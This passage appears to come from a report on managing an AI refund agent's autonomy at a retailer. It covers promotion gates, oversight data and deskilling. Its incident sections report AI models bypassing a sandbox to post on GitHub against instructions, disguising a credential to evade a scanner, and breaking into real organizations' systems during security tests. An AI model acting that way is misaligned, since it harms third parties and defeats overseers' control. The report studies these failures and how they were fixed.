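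| Kind of AI | Reference process alone | AI alone | Dixon's policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 2.0% | −0.4% | 1.3% |
| Fails partway | 5.3% | −2.5% | 5.6% |
| Improving | 4.1% | 7.5% | 5.0% |
| Perfect | 4.7% | 8.9% | 6.1% |

The policy works like insurance. When the AI failed partway, the portfolio's worst fall in value averaged 12.5 percent under the policy and 34.8 percent with the AI alone. But under the policy, a firm with an excellent AI gives up much of the benefit.

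A separate comparison gave Dixon's policy and five rivals the same information. The rivals gave the AI a fixed share of authority, relied on its stated confidence, relied on its track record, pulled its recommendations toward the reference process, or followed rules in the style of American banking guidance. Dixon's policy scored highest for three of four kinds of AI. For the fourth, a consistently poor AI, pulling recommendations toward the reference process scored higher. But the score penalizes giving authority to a risky AI, which is close to what Dixon's policy is designed to avoid. On risk-adjusted investment returns, Dixon's policy only tied with the stated-confidence policy for the best average rank.

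The results on historical market data are less encouraging. With the most reliable set of AI outputs, the AI alone had a Sharpe ratio (a measure of return relative to risk) of 1.56, compared with 0.39 under the policy. In another experiment, Dixon improved the AI's evidence while holding its stated confidence fixed. The policy raised the AI's share of authority from 26 to 76 percent, as intended, but the Sharpe ratio fell from 1.54 to −0.08. Dixon uses these data to examine how the policy allocates authority and doesn't claim to have found a good investment strategy. But a firm would want such a policy to improve its decisions, and these results don't show that it would.

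Several assumptions also make the policy hard to apply outside finance. It assumes the firm can move partway toward the AI's recommendation, as a fund can, but the retailer must either change a bank account or leave it alone. The retailer could instead use α as the share of cases that go to the agent, though Dixon did not test that. The firm must know which hidden conditions are possible and how often they change, so the policy would not account for a new kind of fraud. The policy ignores the AI's stated confidence but uses the AI's probabilities directly to update the firm's beliefs, so the AI can still mislead the firm if those probabilities are badly calibrated.

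Bayesian methods don't remove the need for cases either. If the retailer starts by treating every error rate as equally likely, its 95 percent upper bound on the agent's error rate after n cases without an error is about 3/(n + 1), almost the same as the 3/n given by the rule of three. It can reach a conclusion sooner only if it starts by treating low error rates as more likely, and it needs evidence for that belief too.

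For now, the retailer would do better to keep its gates and borrow two of Dixon's ideas. It should always have a tested fallback available, and it should reduce the AI's authority as soon as the evidence gets worse, even between scheduled reviews.

### How autonomy grows in practice

Most users of AI agents let an agent do more as they get used to it, without requiring it to pass a test first. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) measures this in the company's coding agent, Claude Code, and in nearly a million actions by agents that customers built on the company's models.

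People who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions approved every action automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, compared with over 40 percent for those with around 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with about 5 percent for new users. A turn is the stretch of work between a user's message and the agent's next stop.

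Anthropic suggests that people change how they supervise agents as they gain experience. Beginners approve each action, so they have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction (32 percent of interruptions). The agent also stopped to ask questions, more than twice as often on the hardest tasks as on the simplest.

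The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. The increase was smooth across model releases. Among Anthropic's own staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them, which it calls a "deployment overhang".

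The smooth increase is good evidence that autonomy depends on more than the model, but weaker evidence that people could safely give agents more autonomy. Anthropic compares its longest turns, about 42 minutes, with METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50 percent chance of completing tasks that take a person nearly five hours. It acknowledges that the figures aren't directly comparable, because METR's isn't a running time. Companies that sell agents also have an interest in arguing that people could safely give them more autonomy. OpenAI and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, make similar claims, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

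The figures on experience have other possible explanations. Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so some of the change may just be people adjusting their settings. Experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder work. The comparison covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by February averaged about five a day. These heavy users probably trusted the agent more than most people do, even at the start.

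Anthropic found signs of human involvement in 87 percent of the actions that customer-built agents took on the simplest tasks, but in only 67 percent on the most complex. Overall, 80 percent of actions came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, and 0.8 percent seemed irreversible. Claude classified the actions and sometimes saw human involvement where there was none, so the true level of involvement is probably lower.

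Almost half of these actions were in software engineering, and only a few percent were in customer service. Anthropic accepts that other fields may develop differently, because software is easier to test and review. The study also didn't measure how much harm resulted from giving agents more autonomy, which is what the retailer most needs to know.

Anthropic has since delegated much more of its own work. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic reports that the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" rose from less than 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic uses a scale developed by Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy, and says that none of the work it measured is fully autonomous.

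About 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time. Software checked every action before it took effect and blocked about one in 47,000, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Each week, a second system flagged roughly 100,000 records for further automated review, and people received about 50 of the most serious.

These figures suggest how quickly a firm can delegate when it wants to. Other firms can't tell from them whether that pace is safe, because the index measures how much work Claude leads, not how often it gets the work wrong. Anthropic also calculated the index from its own records and used its own models to rate the work. According to Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, the company plans to give outside evaluators access similar to that of its employees.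 This may eventually provide an independent check.

A more capable model doesn't always warrant more autonomy than the one it replaces. According to The Next Web, the British government's AI Security Institute found in September that, in simulations with safeguards switched off, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra left its permitted scope in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

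OpenAI's own test ranked the same two models in the opposite order. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether a model goes beyond its permitted scope when a task is difficult or impossible. Without the safeguards used in live products, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48 percent of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. The two tests set different tasks, so both results may be correct. But if a firm required only one of them at its promotion gate, its decision about the upgrade could have depended on which one it chose. The retailer should test the new model against its own limits in several kinds of situation, and should not automatically give it the old model's autonomy.

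### Taking autonomy back

AI developers have had to reverse their decisions about autonomy. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model designed to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI tested it before allowing limited internal use, but the model then misbehaved in ways the tests had not covered.

In one case, OpenAI instructed the model to post its results only to Slack, its internal messaging service, but the public benchmark the model was working on called for submitting results on GitHub, a public website for code. Earlier models had given up when confined to the closed environment, but this one spent an hour finding a weakness in it and then submitted the results on GitHub. In another case, the model disguised a credential to get past a security scanner. Many of its individual steps looked acceptable, so a system that approved one action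 at a time could miss their combined effect.

OpenAI paused access to the model and built new tests from the failures. It found that the model tended to forget instructions during long tasks and trained it to remember them. It also added a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions and can pause the work until a user reviews it. Before restoring limited access, OpenAI recreated a small set of the situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. It reported no serious evasion of the safeguards in the several weeks after access resumed.

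OpenAI doesn't give the number of cases or the share it caught. It checked the safeguards on situations it already knew about, which is a sensible minimum but can't show how they would handle a new kind of failure. The weeks without a serious incident covered only this model's internal use. OpenAI published the account on 20 July, the day it discovered that agents in its security tests had attacked Hugging Face.

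It is safer for a firm to base an increase in autonomy on a model version it has already tested than on one a supplier has promised. In September, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests, Reuters reported, citing the Wall Street Journal. A retailer that had planned its Christmas staffing around the new model would have had to change its plans.

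The retailer needs less evidence to lower the agent's autonomy than to raise it. If the agent handles account changes as accurately as the clerks, it saves about $740 a month. If it gets 1 percent wrong, it costs the retailer an extra $7,260 a month. Letting a bad agent keep making changes for a month therefore costs about ten times as much as limiting a good one to suggestions.

A single wrong account change should return the agent to step 1 while someone investigates. This will sometimes penalize a good agent, since one that matches the clerks' error rate of 0.2 percent has a 33 percent chance of making at least one error in any month. If the investigation finds no wider fault, the owners can restore the agent's autonomy under the terms of the gate, with the error included in the count.

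The same rule would not make sense for routine refunds, where the retailer expects 200 errors a month. The retailer should instead lower the agent's autonomy when one type of error doubles or the total cost of errors passes a set amount. It can also limit the change to the affected refunds. If the agent starts misreading discount codes, the retailer can move orders with a code back to step 2 and let the agent keep paying refunds on the others.

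Some reasons to lower autonomy are unrelated to the agent's errors. If the clerks' catch rate on larger refunds falls below 50 percent, their approval no longer gives the protection the retailer counted on when it let the agent handle those refunds. And if everyone is too busy in December to check the 2 percent sample of routine refunds, the agent has in effect moved from step 3 to step 4 without passing a gate. The retailer could have the payment system halve the daily cap whenever a week's sample goes unchecked, and restore it once the clerks have caught up.

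## Learning from use and from failures

Moving some refunds back to an earlier step limits the damage from a fault but does not fix the fault. To fix it, the retailer needs a learning loop, a routine for changing the work or its rules in response to results and failures. Someone reports a problem, someone finds the cause, and the retailer uses the finding to change a test, a limit, a workflow or company policy.

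### A near miss with a lamp

In November, a customer writes that one of the two lamps she bought doesn't work and that the other gets very hot. The refund agent pays her $60 for the first lamp and closes the claim without mentioning the second. The payment is correct, so it triggers no alert. Two days later, the claim happens to be in the 2 percent sample. A clerk reads it, phones the customer, tells her to unplug the second lamp and files a report.

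This is a near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but didn't. Near misses reveal the same weaknesses as accidents, with much less harm, but they are easy to overlook. A firm that counted only wrong payments would record this claim as a success.

An engineer runs the same message through a test copy of the agent 20 times, and the agent ignores the hot lamp in 17 of the runs. The retailer adds test cases in which a customer mentions a danger in passing. The order system now holds any message with words such as "hot", "smoke" or "shock" until a clerk has read it, and the clerk must phone the customer the same day. These are single-loop fixes, because they correct the agent's behavior without questioning what the firm wants from it.

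The engineer then looks for why the agent ignored the lamp. The agent's instructions tell it to settle each claim in one reply if possible. The head of customer service added that line because her department's main target is the average time to close a claim, and the reply about the lamp did very well on that measure. An October reply that refunded a broken chair but ignored a question about missing screws also did very well, and a list of dangerous words wouldn't have caught it.

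The double-loop fix is to change the target. The retailer stops rewarding fast closure and instead measures how many customers have to write again about the same order within 30 days. It also removes the instruction about settling claims in one reply. Claims now take longer to close, so the department looks worse by the old measure, which is one reason to have the chief operating officer make the change. The new measure misses customers who give up instead of writing again, so a clerk should phone a few who have gone quiet.

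### Getting people to report

The clerk could easily have fixed the problem and told nobody. Aviation has faced the same risk for decades. In December 1974, an airliner hit a ridge near Washington after its crew misunderstood how low they could fly on the approach. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the ridge. They told their company, which warned its pilots, but the warning didn't reach other airlines.

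The American aviation regulator set up a reporting program the following year, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could take away their licenses. In 1976, NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, began collecting the reports instead. It removes the names, and the regulator generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. NASA publishes lessons in a monthly newsletter, so pilots can see that someone reads their reports.

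The program has collected more than two million reports. Because reporting is voluntary, they can't show how common a problem is. Nobody can say how many accidents the program has prevented, because so much else in aviation has changed since 1976.

Counting error reports can mislead a manager. In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, Edmondson (1996) compared medication errors in eight hospital units and found that the better-run teams had more errors on record, though she had expected fewer. She attributed this to nurses in those units feeling safe enough to report errors, while nurses elsewhere kept quiet. Eight units is a small sample, but the retailer should still expect the number of reports to rise when reporting starts to work, and it shouldn't set a target for reducing that number.

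The retailer's form can have fields for the claim number, what happened and what could have happened. Reports should go to someone outside customer service who has no say over the clerks' pay. A clerk who reports her own honest mistake shouldn't suffer for it, though this wouldn't protect someone who knowingly paid a friend. A clerk who files a report should also hear within a week what the firm has decided, even if the decision is to do nothing.

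A firm can treat its own minor scares the same way. In August, METR (2026) described two attacks on its systems. In March, attackers stole a key for using public AI models and spent a substantial amount of METR's credits. In May, other attackers probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through an address METR had exposed by accident. METR believes no sensitive information got out, but it treated both attacks as near misses and invested more in security.

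### Anthropic's test incidents

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic then searched the records of its own security tests. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the search covered 141,006 runs and found three incidents in which its models had broken into the systems of real organizations, the earliest in April.

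In each test, the model had to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional company's network. The model was told that it had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that built the tests. One model attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional one and accessed several hundred rows of its data. Another, Claude Mythos 5, published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. The third scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, then concluded that the target was real and stopped.

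Anthropic began the review on 23 July, stopped all its cyber tests that day and notified the organizations on 27 July. Its July account says it took a blameless approach and would make the fixes as if it alone were responsible. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, sets out what it changed:

| Work | When it stopped | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
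| Cyber tests by outside partners | July | Resumed under new practices, including sealed environments and live monitoring |
| Internal cyber tests | Briefly, in July | Resumed with software that blocks escape attempts and alerts a person |
| Higher-risk training environments | For several weeks | Most training resumed, but some environments were still waiting for review or better software |
| Changes to training environments | For about a month from April | Resumed after a rebuild of the system and a new review process |
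| Most new product features | During a security effort that began in April | About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy, and most teams had met the criteria for returning by early summer |

The efforts in the last two rows began before Anthropic knew about the incidents, so they weren't a response to the incidents. Anthropic admits that the spring effort overlooked tests, especially those run by other firms. A retailer could make the same mistake by securing its live payment system but forgetting the copy that a contractor uses for trials.

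In July, Anthropic said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, largely because the models had written that they believed everything was a simulation. In September, it reported that it shouldn't have relied so heavily on what they wrote. It had re-run Mythos 5 from points in the original record with clearer signs that the internet was real, and the model usually kept attacking, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now blames the models' biased reasoning and recklessness as well as the open connection, and it found no single root cause in their training.

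The model that stopped by itself in the July account continued the attack in most of its re-runs, so its restraint, the most reassuring part of that account, may have been luck. This is why the retailer's engineer ran the lamp message 20 times. If she had run it once and the agent had mentioned the hot lamp, she might have closed the report. She also shouldn't assume that the agent's explanation for ignoring the lamp is the real cause.

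The first search had also missed a fourth break-in, from January, which Anthropic found while gathering records to give METR for an outside review. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records and found no other incidents as serious. Its new tests include a task with no permitted solution. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time.

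### What outsiders can check

Anthropic published the record of the Mythos 5 run, so anyone can compare it with the company's account. A programmer independently identified the malicious package, as a journalist describes in *Edition 14* (Hakan, 2026). The affected organizations can check their own systems, although the first two that Anthropic reached hadn't noticed the break-ins.

Outsiders can't check whether there were other incidents, because only Anthropic has the full records. Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, complained in September that the company had withheld its logs and hadn't fully answered most of his questions, including how often its internal models had left their authorized environments in the past year. He also pointed out that the earliest incident then known had gone undetected for about three months and that Anthropic started looking only after OpenAI's disclosure.

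Anthropic has since disclosed less serious cases, according to The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*, which cites Bloomberg. In one, a model sent a false tip about a murder through a police website. In another, agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department. The Philadelphia police disclosed the false tip themselves, so Anthropic is not the only source for that case.

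The best prospect for an independent check is METR's investigation. Anthropic says METR has wide access to records and may speak to employees, who can share confidential information. The initial agreement runs for eight weeks and the two can extend it. METR's other work for Anthropic shows why the terms matter:

- Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's own report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review, though it made no redactions.
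- METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a separate study of how far AI speeds up the company's research, had much better access. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but says publishing the details could help others accelerate, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). A retailer that asks its supplier for an independent review should find out who chose the evidence and who could remove parts of the report.

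### Trying new uses

A firm also learns when staff find a new use for an agent. Suppose a clerk at the retailer discovers that the refund agent can draft compensation claims against couriers who damage parcels. She thinks its claims recover more money, but she has tried it only on claims with good photographs, which usually succeed anyway.

A small trial can settle the question. The retailer gets 300 of these claims a month and assigns each at random to a clerk working alone or a clerk using the agent's draft. After a month, the couriers have paid 40 percent of the claims written by clerks alone and 50 percent of those written with the agent's draft. With 150 claims in each group, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in 12. If the gap is the same after two months, with 300 claims in each group, that probability falls to about one in 70. The agent only writes drafts during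 the trial, so a bad one wastes a few minutes.

The trial should also last long enough for the novelty to wear off. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and compared those who adopted AI coding tools with similar developers a year earlier. In the first week with agents that work alongside them, developers made 259 percent more commits (saved batches of code). Six months later, the increase was 109 percent. Adopters of a paid GitHub subscription with no AI features also had a first-week jump, of 137 percent, but it disappeared. People often adopt a tool when they are about to do a lot of work, so a before-and-after comparison can overstate the tool's effect.

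Before the trial, the retailer should write down what result would justify adopting the new use, and when it will drop the use if it doesn't get that result. It should count the time of everyone involved, including colleagues who clean up afterward. Scientific American reports that engineers can end up helping co-workers with incomplete AI-written software, and that low-quality AI submissions take up the time of some open-source projects' core developers. If the trial succeeds, the new use needs its own authorization record before the agent sends anything to a courier.

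Managers tend to put off trials because the benefits are uncertain. *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (March, 1991) calls the search for new possibilities exploration and the refinement of existing ones exploitation. Exploitation usually brings quicker and more certain returns, so organizations drift toward it and can become very good at something that no longer suits their circumstances. Too much exploration is also wasteful, because a firm that keeps trying new things never gets good at any of them.

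March also simulated an organization whose members learn from its shared beliefs while it slowly updates those beliefs from its better-informed members. When members adopted the shared beliefs quickly, everyone soon agreed and the organization had less to learn from them. It usually ended up knowing more when they learned slowly. The simulation used no data from real firms, but it is a reason not to impose one standard way of using an agent on every clerk in the first week.

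The retailer can set aside time for exploration. Having five clerks each spend two hours a week on trials would cost about $1,000 a month, compared with the $43,000 that the agent saves on routine refunds.

### Whether learning pays

Ransbotham, Kiron and colleagues, in *Learning to Manage Uncertainty, With AI*, a study by MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group (BCG), surveyed 3,467 people and interviewed nine executives. Five questions measured how well a firm learns in general, for example whether it learns from mistakes and tolerates failure. Another four measured how far its people and systems learn with AI. The researchers then sorted the firms into four groups:

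| Firm's strengths | Share of firms | Say AI will help them manage uncertainty | Report revenue benefits from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither kind of learning | 59% | 53% | 71% |
| Organizational learning only | 14% | 58% | 72% |
| Learning with AI only | 12% | 76% | 79% |
| Both | 15% | 82% | 99% |

The second row shows that firms that were good only at general learning were hardly more likely to report revenue from AI than firms that were good at neither. But more of them felt prepared for losing knowledge when employees leave, at 64 percent compared with 39 percent.

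The survey can't show that learning caused any of this. Respondents rated both learning and results at their own firms, and those enthusiastic about AI would probably rate both highly. Successful firms may also have more time and money for learning.

MIT Sloan's *How to navigate the age of agentic AI* summarizes four tensions from the same partners' 2025 study of AI agents, which had more than 2,000 respondents. Firms must balance scale against adaptability, long-term investment against quick returns, supervision against autonomy, and adding agents to existing work against redesigning the work. These are useful headings for a discussion at the retailer, but they don't show where the balance should lie. The study says the greatest gains come from redesign, which BCG sells advice on, but warns that the technology may overtake a long project.

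DORA, a Google research program that surveys software teams, uses measures closer to daily work, such as how quickly changes reach users and how often they fail. Its 2025 survey of nearly 5,000 technology professionals linked greater use of AI to faster delivery but less stable software. The previous year's survey had linked it to slower delivery and less stable software. DORA concludes that AI amplifies a team's existing strengths and weaknesses, so a team with good tests and quick feedback gains more. This fits the idea of a learning loop, but the results again rest on people's answers about their own teams and can't separate the effect of AI from the effect of the kind of team that adopts it.

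### More code and fewer releases than expected

Demirer and colleagues' study is stronger evidence, because it uses records of what developers did. AI tools raised the number of commits by as much as 180 percent, but releases of finished software by only about 30 percent. The increase shrinks at almost every stage between writing code and releasing it:

| Increase after about six months | Tools that complete a line of code | Agents that work alongside a developer |
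|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | 741% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% |

The two figures aren't quite comparable. The 180 percent includes agents that work alone, which cannot release software, so Demirer and colleagues measured no effect on releases for them. Without those agents, the figures are about 140 percent and 30 percent, still a wide gap.

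They attribute this to the later stages, such as reviewing and releasing, which people still do and which more code can't easily replace. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort at the next. A value below 1 means that a large increase in one achieves little if the other stays the same. The additional software didn't lead to more use, either. The number of new iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026, but the total number of ratings for each month's new apps stayed roughly flat.

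The study covers public projects and app stores but not software that firms write for themselves, and it can't measure quality directly. It is also observational, though the developers who adopted AI had followed the same trend as the comparison group before they adopted it.

The retailer would benefit from timing the whole job before redesigning it. If a courier claim takes 40 minutes and drafting takes 10 of them, an agent that drafts instantly saves at most a quarter of the time. Collecting photographs from the warehouse may take 20 minutes, so a camera at the packing table might save more time than a better model.

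In *AI boosts worker productivity*, Eastwood reports that Demirer recommends smaller teams, more people on the later stages and less red tape around approvals. The study didn't test any of these recommendations, and the retailer should check an approval's catch rate before removing it.

### How often to change the rules

A firm that learns quickly can change its rules too often. Anthropic had this problem when training its models. By spring, it was producing new training environments faster than it could check them, and old code had caused several set-up errors. Anthropic froze all changes for about a month and found problems in more than 10 percent of the environments in use. Some faulty ones had stayed in use because reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. The freeze gave staff time to fix faults that had built up while changes continued, but one company's experience can't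 show how often other firms should change their rules.

Frequent changes also make it hard to tell what worked. The retailer normally gets about 20 discount-code errors a month, or five a week. If it edits the instructions on Monday and finds only two errors by Friday, the edit may have helped, but chance alone would produce two or fewer errors in about one week in eight. If it has made another edit by then, nobody can separate the effects of the two.

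Each edit also restarts the count of clean account changes, which takes 1.3 months to complete even with the $400 limit. If the retailer edits the shared instructions every month, it will never finish the count. It could give account changes their own instructions, so that a new rule about lamps doesn't restart the count for bank accounts.

Ransbotham and colleagues note that repeatedly adapting systems can also be exhausting and disruptive for technical staff and everyone else. A clerk who gets new rules every few days will probably stop reading them and may apply outdated ones without realizing it.

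The retailer can use a different schedule for each kind of change. It should tighten a limit the same day if customers could get hurt or it is losing money. Ordinary edits to the instructions can wait for a monthly batch, which the retailer tests as a whole and announces to clerks in one short note. It can make changes of aim, such as dropping the target for speed, when it renews the authorization record, because the people who can approve them are already reviewing the evidence then.

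Firms also need a way to remove old rules. If every incident adds a line to the agent's instructions and nobody removes any, the agent will have more instructions to lose track of each month. The retailer should record which incident led to each rule and keep that incident as a test case. When a new model arrives, an engineer can take out the rule and rerun the test. If the new agent still warns the customer about the hot lamp, the retailer can delete the rule and keep the test.

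## Keeping the skills to supervise and take over

Most of the retailer's safeguards depend on what its clerks know. They approve the larger refunds, check samples of the smaller ones, settle disputed claims and do all the work by hand if someone stops the agent. The ten people on the team learned to do this by handling ordinary refunds, about 1,000 a month each, and the agent now handles nearly all of those.

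Deskilling happens when people lose a skill because a machine now does the work that kept them in practice. A firm can easily miss this loss because nobody needs the skill while the machine is working.

### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of the problem. It is about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Designers automate the parts of a job they can specify and leave the operator with the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate. The operator also has to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Something is usually wrong with the process by then, so the operator needs more skill than on a normal day.

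But operators also lose practice when the machine does the work. An experienced operator changes a setting with a few small moves, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. After years of only watching the controls, an experienced operator may perform like a beginner again. Knowledge fades too, because people recall most easily what they use often. Classroom teaching is a poor substitute for practice, since people build this knowledge by using it and seeing whether it worked.

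An operator who takes over suddenly also lacks a sense of what has been going on. Bainbridge describes plant operators who came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process.

The AI refund agent sends a clerk the claims it can't settle, such as two people asking for a refund on the same order. The clerk used to see one of these among hundreds of ordinary claims, so she knew what a normal order history looked like and which courier had been losing parcels that week. Now she sees only the unusual ones. A short daily note about faulty batches and courier problems would give her some of that background.

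Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because people rarely have to step in. She doesn't measure how quickly skills fade. Some of her argument is about timing and hand control, which hardly matter at a refund desk, but her points about knowledge and recall apply much more directly to office work.

### Two studies of doctors

The best-known measurement of deskilling from AI comes from medicine. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A standard measure of a doctor's performance is the share of examinations in which they find at least one. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centers that introduced an AI system for spotting polyps in late 2021. The centers used the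 system only on some days, so the doctors kept doing some examinations without it.

In the three months before AI was introduced, doctors found adenomas in 28.4 percent of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months after, they found them in 22.4 percent of the 648 colonoscopies they did without AI, a drop of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

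The study can't establish that the AI caused the drop. The two groups of patients differed, although the drop remained after adjustment for age and sex. The centers also got much busier, with 1,382 examinations in the second period, because Poland had suspended its screening program and they could take more patients from the waiting list. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long the doctors spent looking, so haste may explain part of the result. Even with the AI switched on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of examinations, a lower rate than before the AI was introduced. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous ones, hardly changed.

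The doctors did almost half of the later examinations without AI, so they had plenty of practice, and three months is a short time to forget a skill built over decades. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that relying on the AI made the doctors less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they worked without it. If they are right, regular practice alone may not prevent the problem.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it and after they gave it up. (Mori also worked on the Polish study.) They counted examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 millimeters or more:

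| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Neither group did significantly better or worse after using it than before, allowing for differences between patients. The trial could still have missed a modest effect. For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with anything from a 24 percent fall in the odds of finding a polyp to a 12 percent rise, and some of the less experienced doctors did very few examinations in the last phase.

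Pedersen and colleagues think the Polish effect may be temporary. The Polish doctors were still alternating between days with and without AI, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Like the Polish doctors, the retailer's clerks will keep switching between work with and without the agent.

The evidence from medicine is still limited. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study.

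### An accounting firm that lost a skill

Months of data can't show what happens after years of reliance. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) describes a seven-year case at a Northern European firm with nearly 1,000 employees that does the accounts of other companies. Some of its accountants track the value of clients' long-lived assets, such as machinery. A company's accounts and its tax return can show different figures for the same machine. If nobody reconciles them, the mismatch may grow for years and become hard to trace.

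A specialized program did most of this work until the firm withdrew it to simplify its IT. Experienced accountants then found they had forgotten how to do the work by hand and had to relearn it slowly on the job. Clients suffered significant disruption, according to UQ SchoolsNet's *AI and skillsets* (2024). One accountant told the researchers that with automation, "you don't really start to contemplate the deep origin of things".

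The researchers had come to ask about automation in general and had not expected to find this loss of skill. They describe a vicious circle in which relying on software makes workers and their managers complacent. They pay less attention to what the software does, to their own competence and to whether the results are right. The workers' skills then fade, sometimes without anyone noticing.

The study relies on 25 interviews at one firm and includes no test of what the accountants could do before the program arrived. Still, the firm replaced the program by choice, not because it had crashed, so it could have tested beforehand whether its staff could manage without it. The retailer should run such a test before it changes suppliers or lets a contract end.

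Rinta-Kahila (2024) reports that the accounting manager still considered the software highly beneficial and thought his team had simply been complacent. He may be right, since seven years of faster work could well outweigh a few difficult months.

### Deciding which skills to let go

Some skills are not worth keeping. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues give the example of changing gears by hand, which drivers of automatic cars no longer need to do. Keeping up an obsolete skill takes time that people could spend on a useful one. A firm can decide which skills to keep by asking whether people need them to judge the AI's output, take over when it stops or train successors.

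| Skill | Judge the output? | Take over? | Train successors? | What the retailer does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working out a refund when the order has a discount code | Yes | Yes | Yes | Keeps all ten people in practice |
| Entering a refund in the payment system | No | Yes | No | Keeps written steps and rehearses them |
| Coaching a new clerk through a difficult phone call | No | No | Yes | Keeps two people in practice |
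| Sorting the inbox by hand | No | No | No | Lets it lapse |

The question about taking over could justify keeping almost any skill, so the firm should also ask how long the work can wait. Bainbridge similarly distinguishes a plant that is cheap and simple to shut down, where an automatic shutdown is enough, from an aircraft in flight, which someone or something must keep flying. Customers can wait until morning for a refund, but not for a month. The retailer therefore needs people who can handle refunds, but it doesn't need all of them available overnight.

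Clerks may exaggerate how essential their skills are, and a manager with a budget to meet may understate this, so someone should check their answers against what happened in a recent stoppage or rehearsal.

### Whether knowledge of the field still matters

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) offers some evidence on whether better agents reduce what their supervisors need to know. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude read each session and rated how much the user seemed to know about the task. An accountant who had never written code could count as an expert if she knew exactly which rules a program for checking accounts had to follow.

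A session counted as a verified success if Claude judged that the user had achieved the goal and there was firm evidence of it, such as code passing its tests. Novices had verified successes in 15 percent of sessions, compared with 28 to 33 percent for users with intermediate knowledge or better. When a session ran into trouble, novices still reached a verified success 4 percent of the time and experts 15 percent. Novices also gave up on 19 percent of troubled sessions without producing any code, compared with 5 to 7 percent for everyone else.

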